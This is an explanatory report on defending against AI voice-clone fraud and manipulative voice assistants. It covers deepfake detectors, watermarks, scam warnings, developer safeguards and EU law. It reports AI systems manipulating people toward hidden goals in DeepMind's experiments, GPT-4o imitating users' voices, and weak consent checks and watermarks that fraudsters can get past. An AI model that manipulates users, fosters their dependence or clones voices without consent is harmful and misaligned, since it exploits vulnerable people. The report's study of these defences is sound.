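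Some detectors measure features that a person can understand. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested 36 such features and found that the four most useful all concerned the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which changes as the mouth opens and closes. It averaged 666 hertz in the real training clips and 553 hertz in the fakes, and it varied more in real speech. An expert witness could explain this difference to a court much more easily than a neural network's classification.

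A stricter detector catches more fake clips but also flags more real ones. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that the share of real clips it wrongly flags equals the share of fake clips it misses. At a rate of 10 per cent, the detector flags one real clip in ten and misses one fake in ten, while guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent.

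### What happens on a phone line

A phone call can remove the details a detector needs to recognize an artificial voice. The network discards some frequencies and compresses the rest. Calling apps also suppress background noise, and faint traces of synthesis can easily disappear with it.

In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured this by sending real and fake speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. Sukhdeve and colleagues used an existing test set with seven conditions, including landline and mobile compression. The table shows equal error rates.

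| Detector | Clean audio | After transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, all 36 features | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, four formant features | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on clean audio | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on matched clean and transmitted audio | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Both versions end up with almost the same error rate after compression. The four formant features seem to withstand compression better because their error rate rises less, but it also starts higher. The test also included 13 methods of making fakes that were not in the detector's training data, so the phone line was not the only change.

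In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the detectors' accuracy depended heavily on the audio used to train them. Detectors trained on eight public collections of real and fake speech had average error rates between 34 and 49 per cent on transmitted audio, so some did little better than guessing. The detector trained on the team's own clean audio had error rates from 6.8 to 20.4 per cent depending on the service, which suggests that a detector that works on one app may fail on another.

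In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a Microsoft team (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) came closest to reproducing a real fraud call. Eighty people role-played honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre with speech software of their choice. With detectors set to flag only 1 per cent of real callers by mistake, the best system overall caught 88.2 per cent of synthetic voices fed directly into the phone, but only 76.3 per cent of those played through a loudspeaker.

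A system about one-ninetieth the size caught 89.4 per cent of the directly fed fakes after training on similar phone audio, though it did worse on those played through a loudspeaker. This is promising for use on phones, which have limited computing power.

Speed matters too, because a warning is most useful before the victim has said anything important. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average equal error rate of 3.4 per cent from half a second of speech, about as long as a "Hi", and 0.4 per cent from two seconds. These rates are far lower than those on real calling apps, probably in part because the researchers simulated compression and data loss and trained the detector on similar damage.

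Results for commercial detectors on phone audio are still scarce. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's product, describes a public ranking with separate tests for phone-quality sound. As of November 2026, the ranking's operator had not published any results from the phone-quality tests.

Neural codecs, a newer form of compression, could make the problem worse. They use a neural network to shrink speech for transmission and rebuild it at the other end. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that many speech generators use the same kind of decoder to produce their sound, so a real voice sent through a neural codec goes through the same last step as many fake ones. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed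 speech heavily and found that two codecs mainly caused detectors to mistake real voices for fakes, while a third mainly caused them to miss fakes. A bank's software could therefore mistake a real customer with a poor connection for a fake.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) concludes that a detector alone is not enough for account recovery and other risky requests. The results on phone audio support that conclusion. A detector that misses one fake in four can help a bank choose which calls to examine more closely, but the bank shouldn't rely on it alone to grant access to an account.

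### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the audio that people can't hear but software designed for it can detect. *Vishing* (Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research relevant to detecting voice phishing, describes the usual way to make one. Developers train one neural network to hide the signal and another to recover it, and they damage the audio in between so that the first network learns to make the signal survive damage. Some watermarks repeat in every short segment, which lets the software find a few synthetic words inside a real recording.

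A watermark helps only if the maker of the voice adds it. Finding one is good evidence that the audio is synthetic, but its absence is only weak evidence that the speaker is human. The voice could come from a company that doesn't use that watermark, or from a fraudster running free software with the watermark switched off. A legal duty to mark synthetic audio would not stop such fraudsters.

Watermark coverage has grown quickly in 2026. ElevenLabs, whose voices appeared in several of the fraud experiments, has adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The company first watermarked speech made by free users and some paid features, and planned to cover all its audio products during July 2026, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. Nothing it generated before June 2026 carries the watermark. Anyone can now upload a file to a service that recognises audio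 from Google and partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

This could expose a caller such as "Carolina" from the Mexican fraud kit, which uses ElevenLabs. But the victim can't upload a call while she is still on it, so her phone or network would have to check for the mark automatically. The mark would also have to survive transmission over the phone line. Fletcher, writing for ElevenLabs, says it survives trimming, speeding up and conversion to another file type, but none of these is quite the same as sending audio through a phone call.

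Tests of other watermarks give mixed results. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), software detected the published watermark AudioSeal in every clip after MP3 compression, in 55 to 91 per cent of clips after one neural codec, depending on the quality setting, and in none after another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that AudioSeal failed with four neural codecs and survived a fifth. It also reports that training a new watermark against two such codecs made it sturdier, so the weakness is at least partly fixable. SynthID may do better or worse than AudioSeal.

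### Judging what the caller wants

Software can also look for signs of a scam, regardless of who or what is speaking. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose combining signs from both sides of the call. The caller's voice and words may show deception or persuasion. The victim may sound increasingly engaged, and the two may start to adapt to each other's way of speaking. The software should step in only when a scam is under way and the victim is going along with it, because someone who has recognized the scam doesn't need a warning.

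Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues stress that no single sign is enough to identify a scam call. A salesperson may also sound excited and authoritative. The team found very few studies that apply speech technology to voice phishing, and little data to train on. Recordings of lies mostly come from staged situations, such as students hiding a mock theft, and may not resemble a call from a fake bank.

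Two of these signs could be misleading in calls with an emotionally supportive assistant. An honest assistant also tries to engage the listener and adapt to her, so a good helpline call might look like a successful scam. Software that checks for vocal strain as a sign of lying will find little in a synthetic voice, because no speaker is under stress. The caller's request is probably a better guide than the sound of the voice.

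Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, focused on what callers say. Starting from 571 recorded scams in which callers posed as South Korean prosecutors, they trained language models to recognise the scam, explain the caller's intention and predict what the caller would say next. The best model classified 98 per cent of conversations correctly, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o without special training. Three models small enough to run on a phone classified between 74 and 94 per cent correctly. However, the honest calls all involved a real police officer issuing a summons, so the test doesn't show how the models would classify a call from a bank or a worried daughter.

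The researchers then tested whether warnings make people more suspicious. Ninety people heard a recorded scam call in five stages. After each stage, they rated the caller on a scale from 1 (investigator) to 7 (scammer). One group saw no warnings. Another saw one warning in the fourth stage, when the caller asked for financial information. The third saw warnings throughout the call, each with a prediction of the caller's next sentence.

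| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Links the listener to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictions worked and that a single warning was no better than none. But the results in the table suggest that one well-timed warning may achieve most of the benefit. Once the warning had appeared, the people who saw it were almost as suspicious as those who saw the predictions, and in the last stage they were 1.2 points more suspicious than people who saw nothing. In a simple t-test on the published averages,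 the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about 2 per cent, before any correction for testing several stages.

The experiment also made the predictions look better than they would in use. The researchers selected accurate predictions and showed them with a police logo and an alert tone, so the logo may partly explain why participants were persuaded. All participants knew the call might be a scam, and the researchers measured suspicion, not whether anyone hung up or kept their money.

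Suspicion was lowest in the third stage, just before the request for financial information. By then the caller had shifted from accusing the listener to offering help, saying, for example, "We do consider you a possible victim, but we need proof." The call to the retired teacher mixed alarm and reassurance in the same way. The result suggests that a warning should come before the request for money or information, though the experiment can't show that the reassurance made people less suspicious.

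### Why most alerts could be false

Kim and colleagues built their data from equal numbers of fraudulent and honest conversations. Nearly all calls on a real phone are honest, so an alert there is more likely to be a false alarm than an alert in their data.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fraudulent and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest calls, which is 999. The share of alerts that are right is

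95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7 per cent

or about 9 per cent. For every fraud it catches, the detector interrupts more than ten honest calls.

Catching all 100 frauds would barely help, since only 9.1 per cent of the detector's alerts would then be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector flagged just 0.1 per cent of honest calls, about half of its alerts would be right. Screening only riskier calls also helps. If 1 in 50 calls from unknown numbers were fraudulent (another invented figure), about two-thirds of the original detector's alerts on those calls would be right.

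False alarms lead people to ignore warnings, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call warning fatigue. They suggest that software could end a call automatically when it is highly certain of fraud. An alert that is right 9 per cent of the time doesn't justify ending the call, since it would cut off a hospital or a real bank far more often than a thief. The alert is still useful, because a call that triggers it is about 90 times more likely to be fraudulent than an average call, which is a good reason to hang up and check.

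### Screening calls without sending them to a company

Software that judges a caller's aim has to listen to the conversation, including medical news and family quarrels. It also hears the other person on the call, who may not have agreed to it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose that users should have to opt in and that screening could happen in steps. The software would first analyse only the tone of voice, and would analyse the words only if the tone seemed suspicious. This protects privacy, but a scammer who sounds calm and friendly might never trigger the second step.

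Google's Scam Detection analyzes calls on the phone itself. If a caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The feature is available on Pixel phones in 12 countries, and Google is extending it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States, according to the company's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says that the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere. The feature is off by default, and Google warns that it is "not 100% accurate".

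An opt-in feature lets people choose, but those who most need it may never find the setting. A son could turn it on for his mother, provided she understands that her phone will analyse her calls.

Android Authority (2026) reports that Scam Detection does not run on calls from people in the user's contacts. This keeps family conversations private and probably avoids many false alarms. But if the phone recognises contacts by their number, a fraudster who fakes a daughter's number and clones her voice might be able to call her mother without Scam Detection running.

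Spoken scam warnings make sense because people with a phone at their ear don't see the screen, and blind people may not see it at all. But these warnings can also cause problems. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) recommends that users always be able to tell which AI is speaking, because one AI may analyse the call while another reads out the warning. It adds that wrongly labelled calls are a particular problem for blind users. A fraudster could presumably also imitate the warning and announce in a calm synthetic voice that the call is safe.

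### Calling back and safe words

Some checks don't depend on judging the voice, so they work equally well against a human impostor and a perfect clone. Listeners can hang up and call the person or company on a number they already have. Families can also agree on a secret word that a relative must give when asking for emergency help.

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a scam that ended when the target called her daughter directly. Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help. A man told her not to speak and kept her following instructions for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the promised meeting place, Del Mastro called her and learned that her daughter had been at work all day. Calling her at the start would probably have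 saved the money, but the man's orders made that difficult.

A check is much weaker if the fraudster controls it. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, then joined a video call on which all his colleagues were fakes who looked and sounded right. He paid out about $25.6 million. If he had phoned one of them on a number from the company directory, he would have reached the real person. The fraud kit ATHR exploits the same weakness by putting the fraudster's phone number in the warning email. The retired teacher should use the number on the back of her bank card, not one that a caller or an email gives her.

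Hyun, who studies vocal similarity, recommends safe words in Arshad's article. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study about how blind and low-vision people prove their identity, said that fake emergency calls had targeted older people she knew. Her family later agreed on code words without expert help.

There is little evidence about how well either habit works. The kidnapping case shows that a direct call can expose a fraud, and the interview shows only that a family chose to use code words. Nobody seems to have tested whether frightened people remember to ask for the word, or whether a skilled caller can talk them out of it. A caller might say that the daughter is too upset to think, or ask the mother to say the word first. Researchers could test this by teaching the habit to some families and not others, then placing harmless test calls months later, with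 everyone's prior consent.

Even without such a test, calling back seems worth recommending. It takes only a few minutes and does an honest bank no harm. It also makes false alarms easier to tolerate, because a listener who gets a doubtful alert can check for herself whether the call was real.

Both habits only confirm who is speaking. If the widower's own assistant recommends a bad investment, contacting it again will get him the same advice. He would need to ask someone else, such as his son.

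## Limits that developers can build into voice assistants

The company behind a voice assistant can change the advice it gives to everyone, while a relative may only be able to talk one user out of a bad investment. The company can test the model before release, train it to put less pressure on users, restrict its voice and monitor how customers use it. Most of these controls work only if the developer wants them to, so they do little to stop criminals who build their own automated callers.

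### Testing for manipulation before release

Google DeepMind tests whether its models can manipulate people by having the models try to manipulate volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each experiment covered one country and one topic. For public policy, people rated a proposal from 0 to 100. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and for health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

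Some people then had a typed conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as moving them towards the risky fund. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. They gave another version the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A comparison group read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, people could back their choice with bonus money, for example by donating to a campaign group that they later learned didn't exist.

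The table combines the three countries, with percentages calculated from the published counts. The "switched" rows include only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
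| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had a large effect on opinions in finance and a smaller one in public policy. In health, only the version told to manipulate had a larger effect than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in health safeguards made it duller, and participants found it more repetitive on that topic. The effect on what people did with their money was statistically significant only in finance.

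The version told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version. Yet both changed about the same number of minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer, perhaps because people noticed the pressure. A developer who only counted manipulative phrases would learn little about a model's influence. Shen and colleagues got a similar result when they ran detection software on conversations with hidden aims.

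The experiments had no group that talked to an assistant without a hidden goal, so some of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come from conversation itself, which lets people ask about whatever they don't understand. A company also can't assume that results from one country will hold in another, since people in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

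Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, not speech, and they list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need study. The eight tactics they counted don't include pretended affection. An AI model counted the tactics from written conversations, so it could not have detected a wounded tone of voice. A test like this could expose a company's assistant that steers its users, or show how much damage an intruder could do by adding a hidden goal to the system prompt. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, and a criminal would not run it.

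OpenAI tested speech before it released GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for problems including fraud and users treating the model as a person. OpenAI also converted its written safety tests into audio, and GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent in text. But the audio tests scored only a transcript of each reply, and OpenAI acknowledges that the synthetic voices asking the questions may not have represented the intonation of real users.

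### Training for support without dependence

Once a developer has found a problem, it still has to change the model. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, propose a way for a text assistant to support people without pressuring them or making them dependent. Four small AI models score each possible reply, and a formula combines the scores:

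overall score = (1.00 × autonomy) − (1.00 × dependency) − (1.25 × coercion) + (0.35 × support)

Autonomy is how well the reply helps users make their own decisions. Dependency is the risk that they will come to rely on the assistant, and coercion is pressure through guilt or fear. The weights penalize coercion so heavily that a reply would need about 3.6 extra points for support (1.25 ÷ 0.35) to offset one extra point of coercion.

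Suppose a widower asks a voice assistant for the fourth time in one evening whether he was wrong to argue with his son. Telling him again that he did nothing wrong is supportive, but it also teaches him to come back for more reassurance. If the assistant instead asks what he would like to say to his son, its response might score slightly lower for support but much higher overall.

Manir and Oates's system keeps notes on the user's goals, boundaries and stress, and uses them to estimate how vulnerable the user is. It writes several replies, including a more cautiously worded one if the estimate is high, and sends the one with the best overall score. Most of this happens while the assistant is running. They also trained a separate model on pairs of better and worse replies, so that it could write good replies without choosing among several. They tested both, along with an ordinary fine-tuned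 model, on 200 invented conversations.

| System | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.791 | 2.327 | 2.053 | 3.615 | 0.16 |
| Trained on pairs of replies | 3.793 | 2.299 | 1.931 | 3.608 | 0.34 |
| Chooses the best reply | 3.811 | 2.301 | 1.891 | 3.615 | 0.41 |

The system that chooses its replies gained 0.25 points overall, and most of that came from less coercion:

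1.25 × (2.053 − 1.891) = 0.20

Dependency, the problem that matters most for the widower, fell by only about 1 per cent.

Measured helpfulness barely changed, with the support score staying at 3.615 for one system and falling to 3.608 for the other. However, a version that always used the cautious wording also scored 3.615 for support, despite a far worse overall score (−0.15), so the scoring model may be poor at detecting differences in support. The formula also leaves out accuracy, so the woman with the two prescriptions could get an answer that is respectful and free of pressure but dangerous.

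The system's test was also easy, because the same models chose and graded its replies. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's reply in 14, which could easily be chance. Manir and Oates did not test the full system on real conversations or in speech.

This approach is meant for assistants that accidentally steer their users or make them dependent, but it relies on the company's good intentions. An app that profits from dependence could change the minus sign in front of "dependency" to a plus. The same software would then choose the reply most likely to bring the widower back, and it would already have notes on how vulnerable he is.

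### Preset voices

A developer can also restrict whose voice the assistant uses. For GPT-4o, OpenAI allowed only preset voices that it had created with actors. A separate program checked the audio as the model produced it and blocked the reply if the voice differed from the preset. This guarded against unintended imitation as well as deliberate misuse by users. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o had started to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to.

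In OpenAI's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alerts in English and 5 per cent in other languages were false alarms. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live also uses preset voices.

Preset voices make it hard to use an assistant to impersonate a relative or a politician, but they don't limit how the assistant speaks. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same content in writing. It enforced this rule by checking a transcript of the user's request, which doesn't record tone of voice.

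### Consent checks for cloned voices

Companies that sell voice cloning can't limit customers to preset voices, so they need another way to confirm that a speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported in March 2025 that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps to prevent cloning without consent. The table is based on NBC Miami's account of the test.

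| Company | Consent check in 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box stating that the speaker agreed | Anyone can tick it |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | Consumer Reports played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | A clone made with another service could read it |

NBC counts five companies with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI.

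Consumer Reports recommended unique spoken consent statements and watermarks, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A unique statement stops someone from using an old video of the speaker to pass the consent check. But if a clone from another service can read the statement, even a careful company's check depends on its competitors also preventing unauthorized cloning.

At least one company may still have much the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges, based on the advocacy group's own tests, that Speechify asks users to read a script aloud but doesn't check what they say, and lets them upload a recording instead. The group reports that it cloned Joe Biden's voice on the service and had the clone deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

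ElevenLabs has more safeguards. According to its *Safety* page, the company vets customers when they sign up, blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, and requires technological verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* reported that such a check applied to the $99-a-month professional version but not to the $5 starter version. The *Safety* page still mentions verification only for the professional tool. A lower-quality clone may be enough for a fraudster making a short call over a poor phone line.

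A list of safeguards gives little indication of how well they work. In April 2026, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone forbidden voices it had detected, how many of those it had stopped in time, and how many users it had banned for fraud. Answers to these questions would be more informative than an additional policy page. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published her letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo and other voice companies.

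Consent checks can make it harder to imitate a daughter or a trusted helpline. They don't affect an invented speaker, such as "Carolina" from the Mexican fraud kit, because there is no real person to ask for consent.

### How emotional a voice may sound

Developers could also limit the emotional intensity of a voice. In Sympatheia, for example, an operator could halve the two numbers that describe the user's emotion, so that the model would respond to a sad user as if they were only half as sad. Dindar and colleagues did not test this, but they added random errors to the numbers. As the errors grew, the score for emotional fit fell gradually from 4.32 to 3.30 out of 5, which suggests that developers could turn the emotion down in small steps.

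A cap on how friendly and emotional a voice assistant can sound might not achieve much, because it would mostly remove exaggerated voices that already put people off. In the shopping experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moderately friendly and emotional voices sold the target product better than exaggerated ones.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make voices more emotive. A banner above ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) advertises its "most emotive model yet". Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs mentions its "flirty" voices, including one with "a warm, honeyed tone". These voices are presets, so a rule that allowed only presets wouldn't exclude them.

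A narrower rule could have the assistant switch to a neutral voice only when influence is most dangerous, such as when it asks for money, explains how to take a medicine or responds to a goodbye. The companion app from the first section could still mention its discount, but it couldn't sound hurt about the cancelled subscription. Developers would have to test this with users, since a sudden change of tone during a sad conversation could upset them.

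### Emotion sensing, labels and reminders

Dindar and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a system like Sympatheia ask users for permission before sensing their emotions, tell them which signals it collects, keep little of the raw data, and let them switch off the emotional conditioning. They also want developers to test the system on the people who will use it, because emotional expression varies with culture, disability and personality.

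Switching off Sympatheia's conditioning can stop a camera or a heart monitor from supplying information, but the model also learned to work from the voice alone, so it can still detect sadness in a user's speech and respond to it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the tone from the speech before it reached the model, for example by transcribing it.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when users ask it to guess a speaker's intelligence, religion or personality from a voice, and to hedge when they ask about an accent. The share of such requests it handled correctly rose from 60 to 84 per cent. This training controls what the model says about a speaker, but the model could still treat people differently without saying why.

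An AI label is simpler, though its effect on trust in real calls is uncertain. In 2025, ElevenLabs advised its business customers to tell people at the start of every conversation that they were speaking with an AI. Its sample greeting used the term "virtual support agent", which some callers might not understand to mean AI. In its current guide, *Our layered safety framework for AI agents*, ElevenLabs drops that advice and tells customers to define how the agent "represents itself", which leaves the wording to them.

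Labels mainly help people who don't know what they are talking to, such as the retired teacher, but a criminal has no reason to use one. The widower would learn nothing new from a label repeated every half hour. He might get more from a reminder of how long he has been talking, or a notice that the company earns a commission on the investment the assistant has just recommended.

### Monitoring customers and banning accounts

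Businesses that use ElevenLabs' voice agents can turn on several checks. One looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions and can end the call. Others screen the agent's replies for sensitive content or breaches of rules the business wrote in ordinary language. If a reply breaks a rule, the agent can try again, hang up or transfer the caller to a person. A business can also require the agent to verify a caller's identity before sharing account details.

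These checks are useful to a bank that wants to stop outsiders from tampering with its assistant, or to catch some mistakes before a customer hears them. They do much less to stop a business from manipulating its own customers. The check that ElevenLabs calls a "manipulation" guardrail only protects the agent from manipulation by users. A subscription company could write a rule that forbids its agent from guilt-tripping customers who want to cancel, but it could just as easily instruct the agent to do so.

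The provider therefore has to monitor its customers too. ElevenLabs uses AI classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations, and it refers criminal activity to the police. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review, though not specifically for voice. Monitoring can intrude on privacy, because someone who talks to a helpline about a bereavement may not want another company to keep the recording. ElevenLabs offers a setting under which it doesn't retain certain data. This protects the caller's privacy but could leave investigators with less evidence if the helpline misbehaves.

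Account bans usually come after the harm. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the fake Biden recording, but thousands of voters had already received the call. At the time, five of the company's 40 employees worked on moderation.

A banned customer may also be able to come back. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that many of the six cloning services it had tested skipped basic precautions, such as collecting identifying information about customers. If a service asks only for an email address, a fraudster can open another account in minutes. Checking identity documents would make bans more effective, but it would be a drawback for honest customers who prefer to stay anonymous.

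### What people would lose with a flatter voice

A ban on warm voices would hurt some of the people these systems are supposed to help. ElevenLabs' technology gives a voice to people who have lost the ability to speak through illness or an accident. A flat voice would make their jokes and condolences sound alike. A strict consent check that requires reading a new statement aloud could exclude them altogether. They would need an exception based on old recordings, which a fraudster might also try to claim.

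The case for a flatter voice is also weak for people who are lonely but not in crisis. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues gives companies little reason to think that a flatter voice would make a lonely widower safer, and he might enjoy his evenings less. However, the trial did not cover people in crisis or anyone who talked for hours a day.

Developers can keep much of a voice assistant's warmth by controlling its tone of voice separately from its words. The fine-tuning that increased errors in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues changed the wording of replies, not their sound. A company could have a model trained for accuracy answer a question about two prescriptions, for example, and have text-to-speech software read the answer gently. This is straightforward when separate components write and speak the reply, but harder in a speech-to-speech model, which produces words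 and tone together. A soft voice might still make the remaining errors more believable, so the company would need to test for that.

Developers can also forbid particular behaviours instead of an entire style of speaking. The wellness app Flourish, for example, already seems not to use manipulative goodbyes.

### Why open-weight models escape most controls

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. They can then rewrite the system prompt, remove the AI label, add a cloned voice and turn off any program that checks the output. No provider monitors the conversations, and there is no account to ban.

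Sympatheia shows how little researchers can do to prevent misuse. Its documentation rules out covert emotion sensing, surveillance, manipulation, impersonation, diagnosis and high-stakes decisions, but the Apache 2.0 licence on the released code and model additions allows almost any use. The underlying model, GLM-4-Voice, has its own licence, but either licence is unlikely to deter a fraudster. The list of excluded uses may still influence an honest company, whose lawyers could object to ignoring the designers' warnings.

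Restraint that a developer trains into a model is harder to remove than a filter because it is part of the weights, but it isn't permanent. The same quick fine-tuning that made Sympatheia more empathetic could make a model more coercive.

Controls on commercial services are still worth having, because criminals also value convenience. The fraud kit CallFlow relies on OpenAI and ElevenLabs, although its developer could have used free models. If those companies quickly detected and banned CallFlow's customers, the developer would have to find replacements for their services, which might sound worse or cost more to run.

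Open models also have advantages for safety and privacy. Outside researchers can examine them without a company's permission, and a bereavement helpline can keep its callers' recordings on its own computers. But developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they need to test for manipulation before they publish the weights.

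## What the law forbids and requires

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard that starts to cost money, but it can be fined for ignoring a legal duty. The European Union and the United States both allow warm synthetic voices but restrict some uses of them. Their laws place different duties on the company that builds an assistant, the organisation that runs it and the caller who uses it to deceive someone.

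### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans bind providers (companies that put a system on the market) and deployers (organisations that use one). They apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

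Suppose the widower's assistant detects that he is lonely and suggests, in a gentle voice, that he buy something. Whether this is illegal depends on three elements, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

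The first element is the technique. A gentle voice is hardly subliminal, because the widower can hear it. It could still be purposefully manipulative, which the Commission defines as aiming to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's free choice. In one of its examples of manipulation, which is close to the widower's case, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Analysing customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them is lawful persuasion. The assistant's warmth would therefore matter less than whether it had secretly used his loneliness to time the offer.

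The ban applies even if nobody planned the manipulation, for example when a system learned manipulative behaviour in training because such behaviour earned higher ratings. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against likely harm.

The second element is distortion. The technique must appreciably impair the widower's ability to make an informed decision, and he must decide something he would not have decided otherwise. This is hard to show for one person. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini with a hidden goal got many more people to switch funds than information cards did. That suggests some of them would have chosen differently without Gemini, but not that it impaired their judgement, since they may have found its arguments good. An authority can consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, or on a particular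 person if the system tailored its approach to him. The authority's best evidence would probably be the company's records of which voices and moments led to the most sales.

The third element is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission sets no minimum sum. It considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the person is and how many people are affected. The harm is probably significant if the assistant talks the widower into putting his wife's life insurance payout into a bad investment, but probably not if it sells him a €15 upgrade. A company that sold the same upgrade to a million lonely people would take in €15 million, but the practice might still not be banned, because the Commission also writes that the effect on each individual must be significant.

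It is just as hard to tell when the ban covers emotional dependence. The Commission says the ban can cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. It says the ban does not cover an app that uses human-like features and emotion technology to keep people more engaged, without serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Most real companion apps probably fall somewhere between these two examples.

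### Why loneliness is not a protected vulnerability

The European Commission does not count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation" under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, because anyone can be lonely. Extreme poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may. A company that exploits loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a).

The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), could protect him because of his age if the assistant took advantage of a decline in his memory or reasoning. The Commission's examples include systems that target older people with deceptive investment schemes or unnecessary insurance. An authority would then have less to prove, because this ban does not require that the system impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The authority would still have to show that the system distorted his behaviour and that significant harm resulted or was likely.

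Other European laws may cover practices that the AI Act doesn't. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, even if the harm isn't significant. This older law is probably more useful than the AI Act in the case of the €15 upgrade.

### Fraud, mistakes and enforcement

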